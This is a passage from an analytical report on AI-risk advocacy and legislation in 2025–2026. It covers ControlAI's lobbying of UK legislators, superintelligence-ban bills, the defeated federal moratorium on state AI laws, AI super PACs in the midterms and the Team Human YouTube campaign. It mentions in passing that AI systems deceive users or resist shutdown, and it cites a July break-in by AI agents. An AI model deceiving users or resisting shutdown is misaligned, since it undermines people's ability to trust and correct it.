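Politicians responded quickly, mostly with statements. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, backed a more cautious approach and promised talks with the leading companies. In Britain, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference on 15 September that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of those at the forefront of developing AI. She was referring to people in the industry, not to PauseAI, which protested outside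 Downing Street the same day. A week later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that cooperation on AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Trump was harder to persuade. He rejected guardrails while public attention was near its peak, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It called for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court could enforce it.

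Public alarm may explain why Trump wanted an agreement, though the companies had also been asking for rules. The Politico poll helps to explain why he might have preferred a weak one that contained no pause. Among his 2024 voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, and nearly half thought America should stay ahead of other countries even if that meant taking risks. A signing ceremony could reassure the worried voters without annoying the others, much like the ceremonies that Lipsky's city officials held in response to protesters.

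## ControlAI: constituent messages and meetings with legislators

The AI bill that Parliament received on 8 September 2026 came from ControlAI, a London non-profit that had spent almost two years briefing legislators one at a time and helping the public write to them. It started with no contacts in Parliament. It has come closer to institutional leverage than most of the other groups because it seeks out legislators, who can vote on laws and propose bills or amendments.

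### From a cold email to a public signature

ControlAI's staff write to MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Two employees then usually give an introductory briefing to anyone who agrees to meet them. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez counts 140 such briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She gave 126 to legislators and 14 to their staff alone. Many legislators were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so.

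ControlAI then asks the legislator to support a short public statement. With the legislator's permission, it puts their name and photograph on its website. Later it suggests further steps, such as writing an article, speaking in a debate or proposing an amendment. García Martínez learned to mention these steps early after one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

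The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but some legislators did. The wording helped because the sentence on extinction only reports what others have said, which lets a legislator sign without making any prediction. It also helped that the statement doesn't mention a ban, which ControlAI brings up in later conversations.

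### Checking the figures

ControlAI passed 100 supporters among UK legislators in December 2025 and had 125 by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. That implies about 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. The post was written by members of a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI was given the chance to comment on a draft.

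Outside reports broadly agree with ControlAI's figures. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* attributed the December total to ControlAI and named a former AI minister and a former defence secretary among the supporters. Fortune (2026) gave "more than 125" in late July. Neither outlet seems to have counted the supporters independently, but ControlAI publishes their names, so a legislator listed without agreeing could easily complain.

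ControlAI's supporter totals don't bear out García Martínez's claim that the message is spreading "faster and faster". She says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50 the existing supporters began introducing colleagues. But ControlAI gained roughly eight supporters a month up to December 2025, then about five a month until May, though its staff may have been busy with debates and legislation by then.

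Of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it, about 48.5% later signed. This rate is high, but politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email.

Most of the messages went to Americans. Andrea Miotti, the group's founder, reports in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that more than 30,000 people in the two countries had sent over 160,000 messages through its online tools by January 2026, an average of about five each. British subscribers had sent only a little over 10,000 by May, according to lgonza. If all of these went to MPs and were spread evenly, each MP would have received about 15, while Katie Muth's office in Pennsylvania counted more than 30 times as many about data centres.

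lgonza credits the British emails with about five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced about one for every two people who had not already signed. On these numbers, the emails matter mainly if they help ControlAI get meetings or make MPs take the meetings more seriously. ControlAI tells visitors to its website that lawmakers support it "in part" because of constituents' messages, but it hasn't published a comparison of MPs who received many emails with MPs who received few.

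### What a constituent adds

An MP who hears about superintelligence only from a campaign group may reasonably conclude that no voter cares about it. A few emails from constituents make that harder to believe, but they rarely explain the problem well and leave the MP with no obvious next step. A briefing can provide one. A signed statement gives constituents and colleagues something to quote if the MP later loses interest, though it doesn't commit the MP to vote for a particular law.

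Experiments in American state legislatures suggest that hearing from constituents can change votes. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails from advocacy groups' supporters about a bill to restrict smoking. The emails had a substantial effect on how legislators voted. *Call Your Legislator* (2015), by Bergan and Richard Cole, describes a similar experiment in Michigan, where phone calls from constituents made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill.

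Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether legislators respond to information about opinion in their districts. They surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a random half of the state's representatives. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that those who received the results voted more in line with their constituents.

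All three experiments concerned a specific proposal that was about to come to a vote. A New Hampshire representative also has only a few thousand constituents, so a handful of emails stands out, whereas a British MP has more than 70,000 voters and usually follows the party's instructions. Fifteen emails about superintelligence are therefore unlikely to have a 12-point effect.

The evidence on briefings is less encouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures that found no detectable effect of direct lobbying on legislators' positions. ControlAI's conversion rate doesn't contradict this, because it has no comparison group and adding a name to a statement is easier than changing a vote.

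How constituents write also seems to matter. In a survey published in 2011 by the Congressional Management Foundation, which advises congressional offices, 97% of congressional staff said a constituent's visit would have at least some influence on a member who was undecided on an issue. For an individually written email the share was 88%, and for a form email it was 51%. These are staff members' opinions, but they suggest that form messages still have some influence. Form messages can also annoy legislators. In 2010 the British MP Dominic Raab asked the campaign group 38 Degrees to remove his email address from its site because of the volume of identical messages.

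### When software can write the personal letter

Staff value a personal email partly because somebody took the trouble to write it. A chatbot can now produce a thousand differently worded emails in minutes, each with its own invented anecdote. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, tested whether legislators would notice the difference. Kreps and Kriner sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the rest. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was lower by less than two percentage points, and current models write far better than GPT-3.

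The harm extends to people who still write their own letters. Suppose a district has 10,000 strongly concerned people and 90,000 weakly concerned ones. If a personal letter takes half an hour, 5% of the first group and 0.1% of the second might write one. The office would receive 590 letters, 85% of them from strongly concerned people. If a chatbot cuts the work to a minute, the shares might rise to 10% and 2%. The office would then receive 2,800 letters, 36% of them from strongly concerned people. Staff who can't tell which letters took effort will discount all of them, including those written without a chatbot.

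These rates are invented, and they assume that every writer is real. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about internet rules in 2017 were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had also sent about half a million fake letters to Congress. Nothing suggests that ControlAI fakes messages, but fake messages from other groups could reduce the influence of its real supporters.

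Legislators' offices will probably rely more on visits, phone calls and proof of address, which would favour groups with local members. ControlAI has started local "Citizens Chapters", whose members could visit an MP together.

### Alex Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, is the clearest example of a supporter who went on to do more. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he argued that a British AI law should ban the pursuit of superintelligence. In March 2026 he proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The government has since rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI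 Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

ControlAI had meanwhile written a full bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and presented it to the prime minister's office. It publicly invited any parliamentarian to introduce the bill, and Sobel did so on 8 September. UK Parliament (2026) listed his item as a Ten Minute Rule Motion. Under this procedure, an MP speaks for up to ten minutes in favour of introducing a bill, and one opponent may reply. The Commons often agrees without a vote, so the introduction of a bill this way is weak evidence of how many MPs support it.

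MPs can introduce such bills with little more than a title, so the best guide to the details is ControlAI's own draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Under the draft, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to overpower, bypass or subvert the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost the same definition from Sobel's bill.

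The draft also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

- Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and report to the government.
- Developers would have to take precautions against improving four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology.
- Nobody could deliberately work on automating AI research to the point where AI systems set the direction without human approval at each important stage.

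People who developed superintelligence intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for life. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and the court would normally have to order the destruction of the models involved.

These provisions reach well beyond superintelligence. If a company's work materially improved a model's hacking ability, the court would presume a substantial risk that it could help to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove recklessness, but general improvements in programming tend to make models better at hacking, so the bill could restrict much of today's frontier development. ControlAI may want that, but it is much more than the 125 signers of its statement had agreed to.

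More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, they published their request three days after Coxon's resignation. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A month later, the government was still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

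Mondaq gave 13 November as the date for the bill's second reading, the first stage at which MPs debate a bill's principles, and said it was unlikely to get much further. Bills from individual MPs compete for debating time on a few Fridays, and those introduced under the ten-minute rule have lower priority than others. If MPs run out of time before reaching a bill, a single objection can stop it from advancing that day. The government can therefore block Sobel's bill without winning an argument about superintelligence. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use such bills to raise awareness. Sobel wrote that his would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

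### Congress and the Sanders–Casar bill

ControlAI began working in Washington in mid-2025. It advertises briefings for "over 100 members of Congress and staff", which could suggest great access to politicians. lgonza gives a more useful breakdown of 18 members of Congress, plus staff from more than 90 offices, in about nine months. The equivalent of roughly one full-time employee did this work. ControlAI also claims to have helped Americans send more than 195,000 messages, many of which followed sponsored YouTube videos.

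On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a proposal to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September.

| | Sobel's bill, based on ControlAI's draft | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
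| Superintelligence means | AI able to damage national security by overpowering or evading state authorities | AI that outperforms people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Other AI development | Monitoring of computing power, precautions against dangerous skills and a ban on automating AI research without human approval | A pause on advanced AI until a new federal department sets rules |
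| Maximum prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Penalty for companies | A fine of £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher | The "corporate death penalty" |
| International aim | A global ban | A global ban, with export controls |
| Main obstacle | No government support | A Republican Congress and President Trump |

Several current AI-company employees, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, endorsed the American bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass. The day before the launch, Trump had told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." The bill's sponsors want Democrats to make it a top priority if they win both houses of Congress in November, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

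ControlAI advised on this bill but did not get everything it wanted. Miotti says his group shared its own draft with congressional offices in both parties, and that the draft would ban superintelligence while letting other AI development continue, whereas Sanders and Casar would pause all advanced AI. Sanders had already been calling for a pause, so ControlAI more plausibly influenced the ban and the search for an international agreement, which are both also in the British bill.

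ControlAI's involvement in the Sanders bill also gave opponents something to attack. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) promoted a claim that ControlAI had drafted the bill in London, and stressed that Jaan Tallinn, one of ControlAI's backers, had been an early investor in Anthropic. But the article also quotes TIME as saying that ControlAI wrote the British bill and "consulted on" the American one, which contradicts the claim about drafting. The association with Sanders is still awkward for a group that calls itself strictly non-partisan, because many Republicans will first hear of a superintelligence ban as his idea.

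### How much does a backbencher's support cost?

Signing ControlAI's statement carries few obvious risks for legislators. A Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to keep a promise. Peers don't face elections, the 32 devolved legislators cannot vote at Westminster, and no large group of voters is demanding superintelligence. By contrast, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party in October 2011 to vote for a referendum on EU membership. The legislators who support ControlAI haven't yet had to choose between its campaign and their party leaders in such a vote.

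Backbench MPs also have less power than the ministers the industry meets. They can embarrass a minister, but ministers decide which bills get government time. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

ControlAI replies that legislators' public support has to come first. García Martínez calls a public stance "a tangible, verifiable signal" that a legislator understands the problem and wants others to know. She says early supporters felt they were taking a risk because nobody else had signed, and that each new name made the next legislator more comfortable. ControlAI wants legislators to know that many of their colleagues are worried too, so that proposing a ban no longer looks eccentric.

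This is a good defence of the early signatures. It also implies that later signatories risked less, since joining 100 colleagues is much safer than joining three. What some supporters did afterwards is better evidence of ControlAI's influence. Lord Hunt thanked the group for its support when he opened a House of Lords debate on a superintelligence moratorium, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written, and more than 70 parliamentarians asked for it to become law. The government's policy hasn't changed, and Parliament would probably have discussed AI in 2026 anyway, but this bill is unlikely to have reached Parliament without ControlAI.

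Signing a parliamentary motion commits an MP to almost nothing, but it can still lead to a law when enough voters back it. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, launched in 2005, persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion on climate change. Around 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. ControlAI has about 50,000 British subscribers on its mailing list, so it would need many more people to create similar pressure. It may not have long to find them, because elections can remove supportive MPs faster than briefings recruit new ones. The Conservative Environment Network took years to build a group of more than 130 MPs, and had 49 left after the 2024 election.

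## The 2025 defeat of a federal ban on state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, AI-risk groups in the United States joined a campaign against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99–1. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, so most American rules on AI came from the states. Republican leaders in Congress wanted to stop states from enforcing those rules for ten years. This would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

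### From a House committee to the Senate floor

The idea of a federal moratorium on state AI laws came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, who proposed it in 2024, according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill’s ban on state*. In May 2025 Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending package. Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* that an attempt to remove it in committee failed.

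| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | House committee approves the moratorium | 29–24 |
| 22 May | House passes the whole package | 215–214, with one member voting "present" |
| 1 July, 4.24 a.m. | Senate removes the moratorium | 99–1 |
| 1 July, 12.02 p.m. | Senate passes the rest of the package | 51–50 |
| 3 July | House accepts the Senate's version | 218–214 |

The Senate votes and times come from the Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025), and the final House vote comes from the House Clerk. The House Republican Cloakroom (2025) lists the May vote under 21 May, the legislative day on which that sitting began. The committee vote comes from IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.

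House members voted in May on a huge package, so the result is weak evidence of how many of them wanted the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said in June that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had, which alone would have defeated the bill.

Senate Republicans used budget reconciliation, which allows tax and spending measures to pass by a simple majority, without the 60 votes most bills need to end debate. Under the Byrd Rule, reconciliation bills can't include provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* explains that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a funding condition. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to remain eligible for additional federal broadband money.

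The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) described a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, but Democratic committee staff said the entire $42 billion broadband programme was at risk, according to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025). The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted the new wording, but states now had to worry about losing broadband money as well as their AI laws.

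Cruz argued that without the moratorium, states would strangle AI with European-style regulation. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* countered that Congress could wait and override any state law that caused trouble, whereas the moratorium would also have blocked laws already in force. The moratorium threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals in California alone, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

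Over the last weekend of June, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had led her party's opposition to the moratorium, agreed to a compromise with Cruz. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. Reason reports that she wanted to protect laws on recording artists and child sexual abuse material. On Monday evening she abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against the amendment.

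The 99–1 margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz backed the amendment to remove it once he saw he was losing. With all 47 Democrats in favour, the amendment needed only four Republicans. Blackburn and Susan Collins were sponsors and Rand Paul also opposed the moratorium, so one more Republican would have been enough.

### Who opposed the moratorium

Inside Privacy lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents of the ban. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell, names other opponents ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. These opponents had different interests and different ways of pressuring senators.

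| Opponents | What they wanted to protect | How they could put pressure on senators |
|---|---|---|
| Republican governors | Their states' authority | Criticise senators of their own party at home |
| State attorneys general | Laws they enforce | Warn publicly of harms they could no longer prosecute |
| State legislators | Laws they had written | Turn local party members against a senator |
| Child-safety groups and bereaved parents | Rules on online harm | Tell reporters what had happened to particular children |
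| Musicians and other creators | Tennessee's law against cloning a singer's voice | Set a major Tennessee industry against Blackburn |
| Conservative populists | States' freedom to restrain large technology companies | Tell Republican primary voters that a senator had sided with those companies |
| AI-risk groups | Future state rules on the most powerful models | Supply legal analysis and bring other opponents together |

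The governors, attorneys general and state legislators already had institutional leverage and were defending their own powers. The AI-risk groups had the least leverage. Deseret News' *Senate rescinds AI ban* (2025) reported that Blackburn said she withdrew because the compromise could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She was also about to run for governor of Tennessee, so she had good reason to care about the state's musicians and its right to pass laws. After the vote, Cantwell talked about robocalls and deepfakes, and neither senator's statement mentioned extinction.

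### What the calls and letters contributed

More than 100 consumer and child-safety groups lobbied Congress, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). The Consumer Federation of America says its members called their senators. In the last days of June, Cantwell released letters and statements with hundreds of signatories. This shows the opposition was broad, but nobody seems to have counted the calls or measured their effect. The effect of polls and advertising is even less clear.

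The best evidence that campaigners influenced the outcome comes from Monday 30 June. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that advocacy groups went to Senate leaders that day with an analysis published the night before by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group. The analysis suggested that the compromise might not do what Blackburn wanted. Its exemptions covered only laws that did not place an undue burden on AI, so a company could have argued that the moratorium still applied to Tennessee's protections.

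That same morning Mike Davis, a lawyer for Trump, asked Steve Bannon for the first hour of his *War Room* show to attack the moratorium. The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes *War Room* as a show built to get its fans to pressure Republicans. Both men reportedly called Blackburn's office as well, and Davis claims he urged Trump not to endorse the compromise. So even the populist pressure was partly private lobbying by well-connected people.

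Several groups later claimed the victory. Bannon's colleague Grace Chong credited *War Room*, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas called it a win for Republican governors, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Transformer gave AI safety groups a lot of credit for building the coalition, while Thierer blamed Republican hostility to large technology companies. These explanations are compatible. State officials had made the moratorium hard to pass before that Monday, and the campaigners probably helped most by wrecking a compromise that might have won over wavering Republicans.

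Senate procedure also helped. Senators could use floor amendments to force separate votes on parts of the package, so Blackburn could remove the moratorium without opposing Trump's tax cuts.

### Why it is easier to block a law than to pass one

Suppose a bill has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate, the president and a court challenge, and has a 70% chance at each stage. Its chance of getting through all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so its opponents win about 83% of the time even though the bill is likely to get through any single stage. A real bill's chances would be somewhat better, since a popular bill tends to do well at every stage.

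Opponents also have the advantage of needing to agree on less. Everyone in the 2025 coalition could keep the state laws they liked by defeating the moratorium, without having to agree on which of AI's dangers was the worst. To write a federal law together, they would have to decide which systems it covered, who enforced it and whether stricter state rules survived. Some would want no federal law at all. Rand Paul, for example, opposed the moratorium as federal overreach, so he is unlikely to support a federal pause.

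The same asymmetry works against campaigners when they want Congress to pass protections. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that disagreement over preemption had already defeated recent attempts at a federal privacy law. The AI-risk groups had only kept the ability to seek laws in the states. California and New York passed laws on the most powerful models within six months, but neither law stops a company from training such a model.

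### Preemption without a vote

Cruz and the House Republican leader Steve Scalise backed another attempt to preempt state AI laws in late 2025. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reports that child-safety groups, Bannon's allies, AI safety advocates and left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders stayed united and defeated it. The article argues that the backers united their opponents by again offering no meaningful federal standard in return.

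On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some of the federal broadband money. The coalition had defeated a similar funding condition in July, but the executive order did not need a vote in Congress. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

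States could still weaken their AI laws without losing in court. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have contributed, although Colorado had already postponed the original law.

Supporters of preemption in Congress began to offer concessions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group criticised the draft as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal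 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes an objection from Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah: "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

### Leading the Future and Public First

The industry also turned to elections. In August 2025, weeks after the Senate vote, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new network of super PACs called Leading the Future. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns if it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. It launched with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and later said it had $140 million in commitments.

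Public First, the best-funded network opposing the AI industry's lobby in elections, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. It favours regulation rather than a pause in AI development. Much of its money came from an AI company, Anthropic, which gave it $20 million in February 2026.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Stan gives a lower combined figure of $79 million, from an independent tracker that counted only spending on House and Senate seats.

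The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation. The attack also lost Leading the Future a donation, as Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

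### Did AI decide any races?

| Contest in 2026 | AI-related money or issue | Result | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $23 million for and against Bores | Bores lost | The winner also supported AI safety |
| North Carolina, Democratic primary | Over $1.6 million from Public First for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won | She was already in office |
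| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future for the Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost | Democrats did well nationally |
| Montana 1st District | $590,428 from Leading the Future's Republican arm for Aaron Flint | Flint lost | A group critical of AI also spent against him |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First backed Manny Rutinel, an author of the state's AI law | Rutinel won | Democrats did well nationally |
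| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown attacked tax breaks for data centres | Brown won | Voters also worried about prices |
| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa promised a halt to new data centres | Hinojosa won | Her opponent had already restricted permits |

South Carolina is the most striking case. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, and Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also describes a national climate that was strongly unfavourable to Republicans. Researchers could separate the effect of AI as an issue from the effect of that climate by comparing the swing in South Carolina with the swing in similar states where AI hardly came up.

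Overall success rates are misleading. Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First, but Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) looked at 12 competitive races and found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine. Her count includes the cryptocurrency industry's much larger spending, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI money either.

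Even winning candidates may disappoint their backers. Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails for AI.

Exit polls offer more direct evidence of how much the issue mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says the same answers were about AI and data centres, so it is unclear how far they concern AI itself. A voter can also call several issues "major", and the economy, petrol prices and corruption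 ranked higher.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) suggests that opposition to data centres had a limited influence on voting. Most Republicans did not want a data centre nearby but voted Republican anyway. In a close race, a few who switched or stayed at home could still have affected the result. The polls are good evidence that voters cared about data centres, but much weaker evidence that concern about extinction or loss of control over AI influenced their votes.

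### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act to use "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law stronger than the federal one. Three days later the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. A floor would suit many members of the 2025 coalition, but companies might still face rules that differ by state, which the industry wanted to avoid.

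At the start of December, no federal statute overrode the states' AI laws. If every Democrat in the new Senate supported Trahan's bill, it would still need four Republican votes to reach 60. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not yet agreed to the changes.

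## YouTube campaigns and dependence on platforms

On 3 October 2026, a month before the US midterm elections, a group of YouTube creators began promoting Team Human, a new campaign that asks viewers to help bring about a worldwide slowdown in AI development. The creators' audiences are far larger than any AI-risk group's own. But the campaign depends on YouTube, which belongs to Google, one of the companies it wants to slow.

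### Who runs Team Human and what signers ask for

The Spanish-language technology publication Diario TI (2026) names the founders as Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz. Joos advises YouTube creators on holding viewers' attention, and Spartz runs Species, a channel about the dangers of AI. More than 60 creators lead the campaign, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (*AISN #83*). They include Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who films science stunts, and Kurzgesagt, which makes animated science videos.

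Visitors to Team Human's campaign website, *#TeamHuman*, can sign a short statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The organisers want governments to track the specialised chips used for AI and restrict how and when companies build new systems. They also want an international watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries keep nuclear material out of weapons.

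Elsewhere on the page, the organisers also back the 2025 superintelligence statement's call for a prohibition. Diario TI points out that slowing development and prohibiting superintelligence are different demands, and that the AI-company employees' letter, which had 1,386 signatures by 6 October, asks only for tools to moderate the pace. Team Human can fairly tell a legislator that its signers want slower development, but not that they signed a call for prohibition.

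The creators had varied reasons for joining. The creator of Joseph's Machines, a channel about elaborate contraptions, cited the July break-in by AI agents. Lindsay Nikole, who makes videos about animals, wanted to protect the environment and worried about critical thinking and creativity, while Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. Some also compete with AI-generated videos for viewers. Halting the training of more powerful models would do little to solve that problem, since today's models can already make such videos.

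The Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to legislators. In its press release, the center lists Team Human as one of three initiatives it launched, but then describes the campaign as launching with its support. The other two were a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes and a retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators and media executives. Of the three winning songs, only the third-place song was plainly about losing control of AI.

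According to Diario TI, Team Human says it paid no creator to join, but acknowledges that the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some videos about AI safety, which creators must label. Opponents could still use the sponsorships to call the campaign artificial, the danger Leicht saw in organised support. The charge would be unconvincing against Rober, whose YouTube videos bring in about $17 million a year, but a sponsorship could matter a lot to a small channel.

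### Three hundred million subscriptions

The website advertises creators with "300M+ subscribers". This is plausible as a total of subscriptions, since the 21 largest channels listed have about 276 million between them. Rober has 83.1 million, and the four largest channels account for half of the advertised total.

The channels have fewer individual subscribers than total subscriptions, because anyone who subscribes to Rober, Kurzgesagt and MinuteEarth counts three times. Rebecca Zamolo and Matt Slays, a married couple who appear in each other's videos, add 23.3 million and 8.9 million subscriptions, and many of their fans probably follow both. If each person subscribed to three of the channels on average, the total would represent 100 million people. Some accounts are also abandoned, which reduces the number of active viewers further.

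Subscribers haven't endorsed anything either. Most of Rober's subscribers came for his stunts, long before he said anything about international agreements. Several of the largest channels, including Preston's gaming videos and the family channel Fun Squad, appeal to children, so many subscribers are too young to vote, though they can still tell their parents about a video.

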